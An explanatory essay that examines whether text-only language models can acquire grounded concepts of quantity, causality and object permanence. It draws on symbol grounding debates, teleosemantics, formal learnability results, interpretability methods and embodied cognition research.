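# Can systems trained only on text acquire grounded concepts of quantity, causality and object permanence?

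## What the question asks and which systems can test it

Grounding is whatever connects a symbol, or a state inside a machine, to the thing in the world it stands for. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a system without senses or a body can have it, and language models have made parts of the dispute testable. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. A text-only model is trained without images, sound, video or robot data. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, about half agreed that such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Quantity, causality and object permanence (treating a thing as still there when nobody perceives it)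 make good test cases because children seem to learn these concepts by handling the world, yet people's writing also contains a lot of information about them.

Suppose someone gives a text-only model a story in which Anna puts a ball under the leftmost of three cups, slides that cup to the far right and leaves the room. When asked where the ball is, the model correctly answers that it is under the cup now on the right, though it has never seen a cup, a ball or one object to the right of another.

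### Three questions in one

One right answer is weak evidence that the model has the relevant competence, meaning that it can work out where hidden things are in this story and in differently structured ones. The training data may have included the story and its solution. Or the model may rely on a shortcut, such as naming the last position the story mentions, which here happens to be the far right. That shortcut would give the wrong answer if Anna tapped the middle cup on her way out.

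Wrong answers can also mislead. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow from linguistics the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A child can fail a test because she misunderstood the wording, and a model can fail because of the prompt's format. Experimenters also often give human participants instructions and practice trials that they do not give the model.

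A separate question is whether anything inside the model is about balls at all, or whether only the people reading its output connect the words to balls. Referential grounding is the connection that makes an internal state about a particular thing or property, however that connection came about. Sensorimotor grounding is a connection through the system's own perception and action. A text-only model lacks sensorimotor grounding by definition, so no experiment is needed if that is all "grounded" means. It remains open whether a model can gain referential grounding without perception and action. Stevan Harnad's 1990 symbol grounding argument is the classic case for doubting it.

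Another question is likeness, or whether the model's concept of a hidden object resembles a person's. Competence can exist without likeness, since a pocket calculator adds better than any human, yet nobody credits it with a child's idea of number. Reference can exist without much competence, at least in people. Someone who has only heard the name of the Andromeda galaxy can refer to it while getting nearly everything about it wrong. Confusing these questions leads some observers to read a human mind into fluent output and others to dismiss a real capacity because the machine didn't acquire it the way humans do.

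In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides for a debate at New York University, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) distinguished behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one does. He suggested that current models may have the behaviour without the experience. Competence is close to his behavioural notion, but it requires more than one good performance, and whether any experience accompanies it is a separate question.

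His own answer to the title question was that a system without senses could think about itself, about mathematics and logic, and about hypotheses concerning the outside world, but could not fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle. Quantity clearly falls among the things such a system could think about, and causality probably does too, as a subject of hypotheses. Object permanence is harder to place because it is partly a belief about the world and partly a habit of tracking things as they move. That is reason enough not to expect the same answer for all three concepts.

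### What would count as having each concept

Reciting a definition should not be enough to show that a system has a concept. Models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one, a pattern that van Duijn and colleagues discuss under the name Potemkin understanding. The criteria therefore have to test whether a system can use a concept, and a system without vision must be able to meet them in principle.

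Quantity involves four abilities: telling two amounts apart, putting them in order, fixing an exact number, and grasping the successor principle. A system that can fix an exact number gives a different answer when an eighth cup is added to seven. The successor principle is that every whole number *n* has a next one, *n* + 1, and different numbers have different successors, so the sequence neither stops nor loops. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A guest can see that the kitchen is more crowded than the hall without knowing how many people are in either. A car's mechanical odometer counts exactly but rolls over from 999,999 to zero, so it has a kind of cardinality (exact number) without the successor principle.

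To grasp causality, a system must distinguish the effects of an intervention from mere correlation. A low barometer needle often precedes a storm, so an observer learns that P(storm | needle low) is greater than P(storm). Pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather, so P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm). The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the variable is set from outside rather than observed. A system meets the criterion if it makes this distinction in cases whose answers it has not read. The barometer example is useless as a test because it appears in many textbooks.

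Object permanence requires that an unperceived object keep its existence, its place and its properties. If Anna's red ball is under a cup and the cup is moved, the ball still exists, has moved with the cup, and is still red. Psychologists can test infants with looking-time experiments, which infer what a child expects from how long the child looks. Text-only models can't see, so the nearest equivalent is an object that the text stops mentioning while it remains in the world the text describes. For example, the story turns to Anna's tea for 300 words, and then someone asks what colour the thing under the cup is. Researchers call keeping track of objects in this way entity tracking. It is a weaker test than the one infants face, because a system could pass by storing the last thing written about each noun. Simple storage would give the wrong answer if the object were an ice cube left under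 the cup for an afternoon, because the ice would melt even if the text didn't mention it.

### How a language model learns, and how researchers look inside one

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in a model the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, and 7,168 in the larger version of DeepSeek-V4. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, 12 in the small model and 61 in the large one. Each layer recalculates every vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector at the word "ball" can come to carry information about which ball it is and where Anna put it.

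From the vector at the latest position the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares this with the token that did come next. For a passage of *T* tokens the error, or loss, is

L = −(1/*T*) Σ ln p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

and after each batch of passages an algorithm shifts all the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. If the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.05 and the next word was "cup", that word contributes −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The experimenters behind *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether a language model can discover zero, trained GPT-2-sized models for 98,000 steps, each with 480 passages of 1,024 tokens. That makes some 48 billion predictions. The model with unfiltered web text ended at a loss of 2.99, which amounts to giving the right token a probability of about one in twenty (as a geometric mean).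 Nothing in the formula mentions cups, causes or numbers. If states that track them appear inside the network, they appear because they helped with prediction.

Developers then usually train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score from a program or another model. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

To test whether a model keeps track of Anna's ball, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that tests whether information can be read from the model's internal activity. The researcher runs a few thousand cup stories through the model, saves the vector **h** at the final token of each, and fits a classifier, softmax(W**h** + **b**), to predict left, middle or right. Accuracy well above chance, which is one in three, on new stories means that the vectors contain the ball's position in an easily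 readable form. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself, in which case its success is little evidence about the model. They also caution that a model may contain information that does not affect its answers.

Activation patching addresses the second of those worries. The researcher runs one story in which the ball ends up on the left and another in which it ends up on the right, copies a vector from the second run into the same place in the first, and lets the first run continue. If the answer flips from left to right, the copied vector causally affects the answer. If nothing changes, the probe may have found information the model doesn't use, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere too. Van Duijn and colleagues rate evidence from interventions as the strongest available for claims about machine cognition. They also rate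 it as scarce, because it requires access to a model's weights and so mostly comes from small models and narrow tasks.

This is very good evidence of competence. It can also bear on likeness, since researchers can compare the layout of a model's vectors with human judgements. It is much weaker evidence of reference, because the researcher supplied the label "left" for the probe's output, and a sceptic can accept every patching result while denying that the vector is about a place.

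### Why clean tests are rare

The ideal test subject would be capable enough for its failures to be informative, open enough for researchers to patch its internal activations, and trained without any images. Few models in late 2026 meet all three conditions.

Most leading models are now multimodal, meaning that they learn from text together with images, video or sound. *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released* (Skalski, 2026) tested that model on finding and counting objects in images, so its abilities can't be used as evidence of what text alone teaches about quantity. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have also moved beyond text. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka) notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was a text-only model and that its successor, K2.5, has vision. *Day-0 Model Support*, a list kept by the makers of SGLang, a program for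 running open models, includes Kimi K3, from July 2026, as a vision-language model. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with an index score of 337, against 368 for the best public closed model (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

A text-only model can also be interactively trained, meaning that its developers trained it on the results of its own actions, usually in coding environments or with other software tools. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback on the words "delete" and "file", as van Duijn and colleagues observe. They add that this feedback arrives mostly as text and changes the model's weights only if developers train on records of such sessions. Some developers do. DeepSeek mixed agentic data (records of models working through tasks with tools) into the middle of training and later applied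 reinforcement learning, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, lists reinforcement learning in its release notes for GLM-5.1. Interactive training makes a large difference for causality, because changing one line of a program and running it again is an intervention. A model trained on thousands of such runs has learned from the results of interventions as well as from descriptions of causes.

Among current open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4 has the best-documented claim to be text-only. Its developers describe a training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories", and they list multimodal abilities as still in progress. They come close to saying that no images were used, but don't say so explicitly. Later DeepSeek releases have vision, according to SGLang's list, so the text-only label applies to V4 itself and not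 to the whole family.

Z.ai lists text as the only input and output of GLM-5.2, and says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model and that all its improvements come from later training. SGLang tags GLM-5.3 as multimodal, but this is probably a mistake, since the same list calls GLM-5.3-Flash the first natively multimodal model in the series. The inputs a model accepts are also weaker evidence than its training data for whether it is a text-only system. Amazon lists Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, under text generation, which describes its output but not its inputs or training data.

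GLM-5.3 is capable, at least at programming. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, it solved 69.5% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9%.

Outsiders cannot fully check any of this without the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Even an honest developer would have trouble certifying a modern web corpus, because some web text now comes from models that process images.

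Researchers who want to be certain what a model was trained on have to use smaller or older models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code, and lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as open source. One Pythia model has 410 million parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, just under one pass through a public text collection called the Pile, according to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026). The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has nearly 4,000 times as many parameters and trained on about 110 times as much text. If Pythia loses track of Anna's ball, its small size may be the reason, and if DeepSeek-V4 keeps track of it, the ability may come from text or from tool use. Training a model from scratch on a controlled corpus, as in *Nothing from Something*,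 makes the training data certain, but a failure could still be due to the model's size.

Filtering the training text cannot remove the influence of its writers' bodily experience. People with hands, eyes and a sense of balance wrote nearly all the text these models learn from, or wrote the text that earlier models learned from, and they wrote it for readers with similar bodies. Success by a text-only model would therefore show that a learner without a body can acquire a concept from text written by people with bodies. It would not test the older claim that a concept can enter the language only if somebody has had a body.

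## The symbol grounding argument and its answers

The best-known argument that symbols cannot get their meaning from other symbols is older than language models. Harnad made it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) against the classical artificial intelligence of the time, whose programs stored knowledge as symbols and reasoned by explicit rules. He asked how a symbol could mean something to the system that uses it, not just to the people who read the output.

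### Harnad's argument

The argument starts by defining a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for combining them. The shapes of the tokens are arbitrary, the rules depend only on those shapes, and an observer can give the whole system a consistent interpretation. A program that stores UNDER(BALL, CUP) and derives OVER(CUP, BALL) fits the definition. It would run just as well if the programmer replaced the four words with Q7, Q8, Q9 and Q10.

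Harnad argues that the interpretation therefore comes from outside the program. Its symbols have meaning the way words in a book do, because somebody reads them. But nobody has to interpret Anna's thought about the ball for it to be about the ball, so Harnad concludes that thinking can't consist of symbol manipulation alone.

Harnad's dictionary example is meant to show that a symbol system cannot supply its own interpretation, however large it is. In the first version, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese words. This is very hard but perhaps possible, because cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on a language they already knew and on their experience of the world. In the second version, the learner has no first language and no such experience. Harnad thinks this task is impossible,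 and that a purely symbolic program faces it.

His solution is to tie some symbols to perception. The system would keep "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of what objects project onto its sensors, and "categorical" ones, which retain only the features that distinguish a category, such as horses, from everything else. The names of these categories would be grounded, and other words could be grounded by defining them with those names. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight.

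It is hard to deny the argument's conclusion that some symbols need a connection to the world that isn't just more symbols. Most of the later dispute is about the further claim that perception must provide this connection. That claim is easier to accept for the concept of a horse than for object permanence. Nobody can see a ball hidden under a cup, so the idea that it is still there has to come from somewhere else, such as memory, inference or an innate expectation.

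Harnad's symbol grounding argument built on John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980, and people often treat the two as the same. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and follows a program's rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Harnad asks the narrower question of what connects words to things, which may have an engineering answer. In *Language writ large* (2025), he explains why Searle's argument fails against a robot. Searle can carry out every step of a text program himself and report that he still understands nothing. He cannot take over a robot's seeing and grasping by following written rules, so he cannot make the same report about the robot.

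Language models fit Harnad's 1990 definition of a symbol system badly. He denied at the time that neural networks were symbol systems, and he proposed using them to learn the sensory features that distinguish a category. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023) he answers that vectors are mathematical symbols like any others, and that a computer manipulates them without regard to meaning. The arithmetic does ignore meaning, but the position of a word's vector is not arbitrary in the way Q7 is, because training puts words with similar uses close together. Harnad has a better point about the input. He wanted networks to connect names with what objects project onto the senses, and a text-only model receives only the names.

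### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. In the version retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never encountered a coconut or a tree, and its messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

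Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus's signals are not about coconuts. They also predicted that its ignorance would eventually show. If asked how to build a coconut catapult, for example, it would have nothing useful to say. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the thought experiment the castaways may never notice the switch. The prediction about competence has held up poorly, but this does not affect the claim about reference, which never depended on the octopus making mistakes.

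### What a perfect learner could get from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the claim about competence mathematically. Bender and Koller had also argued that a learner who sees only source code could not work out what the code computes. Critics replied that programmers write tests, such as `assert x == 3`, which reveal the results. Ordinary language contains similar assertions. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" asserts that two descriptions refer to the same animal, and people mostly try to say what is true.

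Merrill and colleagues gave their learner far more help than any real text would. It can consult an assertion oracle, an imaginary source that correctly answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

ℵ(*e*, *e*′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦*e* | κ⟧ = ⟦*e*′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

Here ⟦*e* | κ⟧ is the value of expression *e* when the text κ surrounds it. The learner uses the oracle to give each expression an internal code. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then determine from two expressions' codes and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program can always do this correctly, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

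This is possible when the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Take a language of sums written with the characters +, 1, 2, 3 and 4. To find a code for "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the empty string at position 0, and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as "2+2". The first match is "4", at position 5, after the empty string, "+", "1", "2" and "3", so "2+2" gets the code 5. "1+3" also gets 5, while "1+2" matches "3" and gets 4. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself. Since context never changes a value, expressions with the same code have the same value wherever they are valid.

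However, the code 5 is only a label, with no connection to four of anything, and the learner can't infer from equality alone that four is more than three. Merrill and colleagues extend the result to other semantic relations, so an oracle for "less than" could supply the order. The learner would then have more of the structure of arithmetic, but its codes would still not be linked to cups.

Most languages are not strongly transparent. The variable *x* can be 2 in one program and 9 in the next, and "it" can refer to Anna's ball or Anna's tea. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small programming languages in which the learner fails for this reason. Each program contains a visible number *n* and a constant M that the learner cannot see. Each language has its own M, and in one language M is infinite. The function `leq()` returns whether *n* < M, and the learner has to work out when `leq()`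 equals `True`.

Suppose the learner queries *n* = 3, *n* = 40 and *n* = 500, and the oracle returns "same" each time. These answers fit both an infinite M and M = 501. The learner must eventually stop querying and fix its codes, and since it received identical answers in both cases, it produces identical codes. But at *n* = 501 the two expressions differ if M is 501 and agree if M is infinite, so the codes are wrong for one of the languages. More queries don't help, because if the largest *n* queried is *N*, the same problem arises with M = *N* + 1. No program can emulate the whole family, and in that sense emulation is uncomputable.

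The result is correct but narrower than it sounds. Context-dependence can make emulation impossible, but it doesn't always. A learner that already knows M has no difficulty, and if *n* never goes above 1,000, a learner can find where the answers change in about ten questions by halving the range each time. The definition also counts a single error anywhere as failure, a standard no human speaker meets. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

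A more basic reservation is that the proof relies on the learner having only finitely many observations, and senses wouldn't change that. Someone who drops 500 balls into a dark box and finds that they all fit can't tell whether the box has room for just one more or has no bottom. Likewise, no amount of counting shows that the numbers never run out, so a child or machine that grasps this successor principle has gone beyond the examples. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the limits of induction than about what text lacks.

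### Meaning as a place in a structure

Emulation requires only that a learner get the relations right. Some views hold that those relations are a large part of meaning. A concept's conceptual role is the pattern of inferences and relations that links it to other concepts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) attributes a view of this kind to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill. On their view, an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states, and a language model can therefore learn a significant part of meaning from text. The word "and" is an easy case. Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B", has nothing left to learn about it. "Seven" is nearly as easy, since it comes after six and before eight and is the sum of three and four, but "cup" is harder.

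The standard objection is that one structure fits many different sets of things. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose someone knows only that a relation puts three things in order. Three cups in a row fit that description, and so do three successive Tuesdays. Any three objects fit, because a relation in the mathematical sense is a set of ordered pairs, and one can always choose pairs that put the objects in order. Newman concluded that someone who knows only the world's structure knows almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

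Hilary Putnam later applied the idea to whole languages. Suppose a rule π swaps Anna's ball with the Moon and leaves everything else unchanged. We can then reinterpret each name *a* as a name for π(*a*), and each relation R as holding between π(*x*) and π(*y*) exactly when R originally held between *x* and *y*. Every sentence keeps its truth value. "The ball is under the cup" now means that the Moon bears a contrived relation to the cup, one that holds exactly when the ball is under the cup. Every valid inference also stays valid, so the conceptual roles are unchanged. If these roles alone fixed meaning, nothing would make "ball" refer to balls.

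David Lewis replied that words refer to natural properties and relations where they can, so contrived relations like the one involving the Moon are poor candidates for what words mean. This restriction helps if the structure is rich enough to have few natural matches. It is useless when there is little structure, since cups from left to right and Tuesdays from earlier to later are both natural orders. Anders Søgaard argues that reference itself is probably learnable from raw text, because higher-order patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and modalities (again as summarized by Xie and Alanwar).

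A more direct reply is causal. People wrote "ball" because of balls, not because of the Moon. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) applies a version of this reply to language models, arguing that if they have referential grounding, it is because people's use of words to refer to things left traces in the relations among words, and training turned those traces into stable numerical relations. I think this reply works, but it gives up the claim that conceptual role is enough, because it makes reference depend partly on the causal history of the words.

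Putnam's argument is also not specific to machines, since it applies equally to the relations among a person's thoughts or among the patterns on a retina. If it showed that text-only models can't refer, it would show that people can't either. Since people do refer, something besides structure must determine what their words refer to, and a model might have access to it too.

The objection threatens object permanence more than pure number or general causal structure. It hardly matters for pure numbers, because many philosophers of mathematics hold that the number seven is just a position in an infinite sequence. General causal structure also doesn't depend on particular objects, since the same diagram can describe a lever or a fuse. But believing that a particular ball is still under a particular cup requires a link to that ball, which structure alone does not provide.

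### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Harnad that there is a grounding problem but reject his solution. A text-only model places each word's vector by its relations to other words, so its vectors appear to be defined only by one another, like the symbols in Harnad's argument. They call this the vector grounding problem. They argue that part of the confusion comes from researchers using "grounding" to mean five different things.

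| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with "cup" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | The word and actual cups |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and the same system's sensory or motor representations | The word and the look of a cup or the feel of its handle |
| Relational | A representation and other representations | "Cup", "saucer" and "container" |
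| Communicative | The interpretations of people in a conversation | Two people settling which cup "the old one" is |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of information | The word and an entry in a crockery catalogue |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents. The other kinds link representations to each other, or speakers to each other, and assume that something in the chain already refers. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this objection to Harnad, and to embodied theories such as Lawrence Barsalou's if anyone offers them as an answer to this problem. Linking the word "cup" to a mental image of a cup doesn't explain what makes the image about cups. Harnad partly conceded this in 1990, when he wrote that an icon no more means its object than a camera's image does. His answer was that sensory representations need no interpreter, because objects cause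 them. That is reasonable, but it relies on causation rather than perception, and cups can affect a machine by means other than light.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Both conditions come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what evolution or learning selected it to do.

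The account needs both conditions because information alone is too common to make something a representation. Smoke carries information about fire, tree rings about age, and every effect about its causes, but unlike a representation, none of these can be mistaken. Requiring a function makes error possible. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that doesn't pump is failing at its function. Similarly, evolution preserved certain neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges, so one of these neurons misrepresents when it fires at an illusory edge.

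Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only models meet the first condition indirectly. Cups affect people, people write about cups, and the writing shapes the model's weights. Most people have no more direct contact with enriched uranium than this, but their thoughts can still refer to it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because next-token prediction rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. The paper's main argument therefore concerns later training. For example, human raters might compare two answers about Mars, one saying it has two moons and the other saying it has three. They prefer the accurate answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Internal states that help produce "two" persist because Mars does have two moons. The paper's case for prediction alone is similar but more cautious. In a domain with strict rules,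 such as the written record of a board game, tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move, so training may select internal states that track it.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a fairly marginal later stage of training should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when the earlier stage produces most of its ability. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and reference are separate matters. Even a simple animal can have states that represent something, and a complex machine may lack such states even if its output is impressive.

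They also accept that if an untrained model's random starting weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, its states would refer to nothing, because no process selected them for anything. Yet it would give the same answers to every question. If they are right, probes and activation patches alone could not settle whether a model's states refer, since both models would give identical results. The evidence about selection has to come from training records.

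A model's states could refer to things in the world, including something real about hidden objects, without matching any concept that people have. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that the contents of these states may be partly or wholly "alien", because training favors whatever distinctions help with prediction or reward.

### Is second-hand contact enough?

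Harnad was unpersuaded. In *Vector Grounding?* he describes direct grounding as the ability to recognise a word's referents and manipulate them. Not every word needs direct grounding. He and his collaborators analysed dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1,000 words, which they call a minimal grounding set, would be enough to reach all the others through definitions alone. Someone who has learned those words from experience can learn about uranium from a book. A text-only model has learned none of them from experience, so Harnad holds that it can't learn what other words mean even indirectly.

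He gives the same answer to the comparison with blind people, who know a great deal about the visible world from what others tell them. He says they understand those descriptions because they have other kinds of direct experience.

In *Language writ large*, Harnad admits that the models' performance surprised him and that nobody fully understands it. He suggests that language itself may help at very large scale, partly because propositions come to resemble what they describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to this resemblance, as when a story tells events in the order they happened. Both sides therefore agree that the form of text partly reflects the world, but they disagree about whether a learner that has only text can refer to anything.

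Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé (2025) used a framework from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them, to reach a conclusion close to Harnad's. They argue that a language model circumvents the grounding problem without solving it, because it works with content that people have written about the world, not with the world itself. Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), agrees that the models are ungrounded but prefers to call the workaround "cheating". He also thinks the framework gives too little weight to action, because grounding a word takes more than receiving inputs and naming them. He accepts that a model can teach a person new words, as a dictionary can, because only the learner needs to have grounding already.

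The argument depends on whether the learner itself must have had some direct contact with the world. The dictionary example doesn't establish that it must. It shows that definitions only help someone who already understands some words, but a causal chain through other people's writing is not a definition. The uranium example, on the other side, is weaker than it first appears, because everyone who refers to uranium by hearsay has had direct contact with thousands of other things. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on other people makes it substantially different from the biological case.

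Florin Cojocariu challenges the second condition, selection. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), he compares a language model with a frog that catches flies. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly also suffers from its mistakes. In a language model, these roles are separate. A rater compares the model's answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from the rater's.

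If every rater believed that Mars had three moons, training would favour the answer "three". Perhaps, then, the function of the selected states is to match what raters believe, and they match the actual number of moons only because raters are usually right. Coelho Mollo and Millière need a reason to prefer their own description of what training selects for. They regard general worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided, but matching raters' beliefs is a specific rival description.

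The objection has less force against newer training methods. When a developer rewards a model for code that passes a test, the score depends on what the program did when it ran. That gives the model's states a standard of success independent of anyone's opinion, at least for programs and what they compute, though not for physical objects such as cups. Cojocariu could also reply that the model still receives the results as text.

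Cojocariu's other example is less convincing. Settlers on Mars take along a language model trained on Earth. For them, "outside" soon means a lethal near-vacuum, but the model still recommends going outside for fresh air. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model tracks text and not the world. But someone who wakes from a ten-year coma also says outdated things, because they are talking about a world that has since changed. The model's advice could likewise be bad because its words are about Earth.

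### Could anything think without senses?

Chalmers traces the doctrine behind Harnad's insistence on direct contact to Thomas Aquinas, who held that nothing is in the mind that was not first in the senses, and to the eighteenth-century philosophers Diderot and Condillac. He counters them with a thought experiment by the Persian philosopher Avicenna, from about 1027. In it, a man comes into existence fully formed, floating in air he cannot feel, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna was sure that this man would still affirm his own existence.

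If that is right, thinking does not require present sensation. The example is much weaker evidence about whether learning does, because the man arrives with an adult mind with unspecified contents. A text-only model is almost the reverse case, since it starts from random weights and receives a vast amount of input, none of it sensory in the human way. In 2023, Chalmers compared multimodal models with text-only ones and found that the multimodal models sometimes did slightly better on tasks both could attempt, and sometimes did not. He took this as some evidence against the doctrine. But it concerns competence, so Harnad could accept it without giving up any of his claims about reference.

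Avicenna's floating man, who has no sensory experience, could still count his own thoughts. He could also decide to think of something and notice what came to mind next, which is a modest kind of causal intervention. But he has never perceived an object, so he would have little reason to suppose that objects last. A text-only model has more evidence of object permanence, since people often write about things like keys they left in a drawer and found there the next day.

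## What bodies and senses are said to contribute to concepts

Harnad's argument requires some symbols to connect to perception, but it leaves open what seeing and handling cups contribute to the concept of a cup. Embodied views of cognition hold that concepts depend on, or partly consist of, perceiving and acting with a body. These views vary widely in strength, and not all of them rule out learning concepts from text alone.

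### Simulation, metaphor and acquisition

Lawrence Barsalou's 1999 theory of perceptual symbol systems holds that people make concepts from stored traces of the parts of perception and action they attend to, such as the curve of a cup's handle or its weight in the hand. Related traces form a "simulator", and thinking about a cup means running the simulator, which partly re-enacts seeing or holding one. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) explain in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that people construct each simulation to suit the occasion, so they can think about a dragon without having met one. If this view is right, a text-only learner lacks the traces it would need to make concepts. It could still learn what people write about cups, but it should do badly on questions that people answer by picturing the scene and seldom discuss in print, such as whether a tennis ball fits under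 an espresso cup.

Abstract concepts need a different explanation, because nobody can see or hold what they stand for. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that arithmetic extends what people learn from handling things. In their account, people understand addition as putting piles together, subtraction as taking some away, and the number line as a path to walk along. Other theorists similarly derive causality from force. A child feels a heavy door resist and then give way, and later understands "the shortage pushed prices up" by analogy. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* cites evidence that such metaphors affect thought as well as speech. English speakers call musical notes high or low, Farsi speakers call them thin or thick, and the two groups seem to think about pitch differently. But many abstract words, such as "fun"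 and "chance", don't fit the theory neatly.

On this metaphor view, whether a text-only learner can acquire arithmetic concepts depends on what the metaphor carries over. If it carries over the experience of heaping up stones, the learner has only the words of arithmetic. If it carries over a structure, such as the fact that adding three stones to a pile and then taking three away leaves as many as before, the learner might find the same structure in sentences about stones or in written sums. In that case, bodily experience would explain how people acquired arithmetic but would not be the only way to acquire it.

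A more modest claim is that concepts need a body only while someone is acquiring them. In the preceding post of the same series, *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott suggests that simulation might help children understand language and remain in adults only as a vestige. On this view, an adult who went blind or lost the use of her hands would keep her concepts, but a learner that never had senses, such as a text-only model, could not begin to acquire them. Experiments showing that adults can think without simulating anything therefore don't count against it. The view is perhaps most plausible for object permanence, because babies might have to lose and find many toys before they expect objects to keep existing out of sight.

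### Evidence from ordinary adults

Reading "lick", "pick" or "kick" raises activity in the brain areas that control the mouth, hand or foot, respectively (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023). Their consensus paper, *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, argues that simulation plays a real role. Behavioural evidence also seems to support this. People who have just read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread.

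However, neither finding shows that understanding depends on simulation. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza proposed in 2008 that concepts are amodal symbols, meaning that their format isn't specific to any sense. They proposed that these symbols are linked to perceptual and motor systems, and that activity spreads along the links. The activity that "kick" sets off in the foot area could then be a by-product that understanding doesn't need, which Trott compares to the exhaust fumes from a running engine. The eagle result fits this account too, because a reader who has merely stored the fact that the wings are out will still be quicker to accept the matching picture.

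Mahon and Caramazza's account weakens the simulation view's objection to text-only learners, because amodal symbols aren't tied to any particular sense. But it describes people who have had senses all their lives, and it doesn't explain how a learner with no senses would acquire the symbols. Mahon and Caramazza also allowed that a concept without links to perception may be "isolated" or "impoverished".

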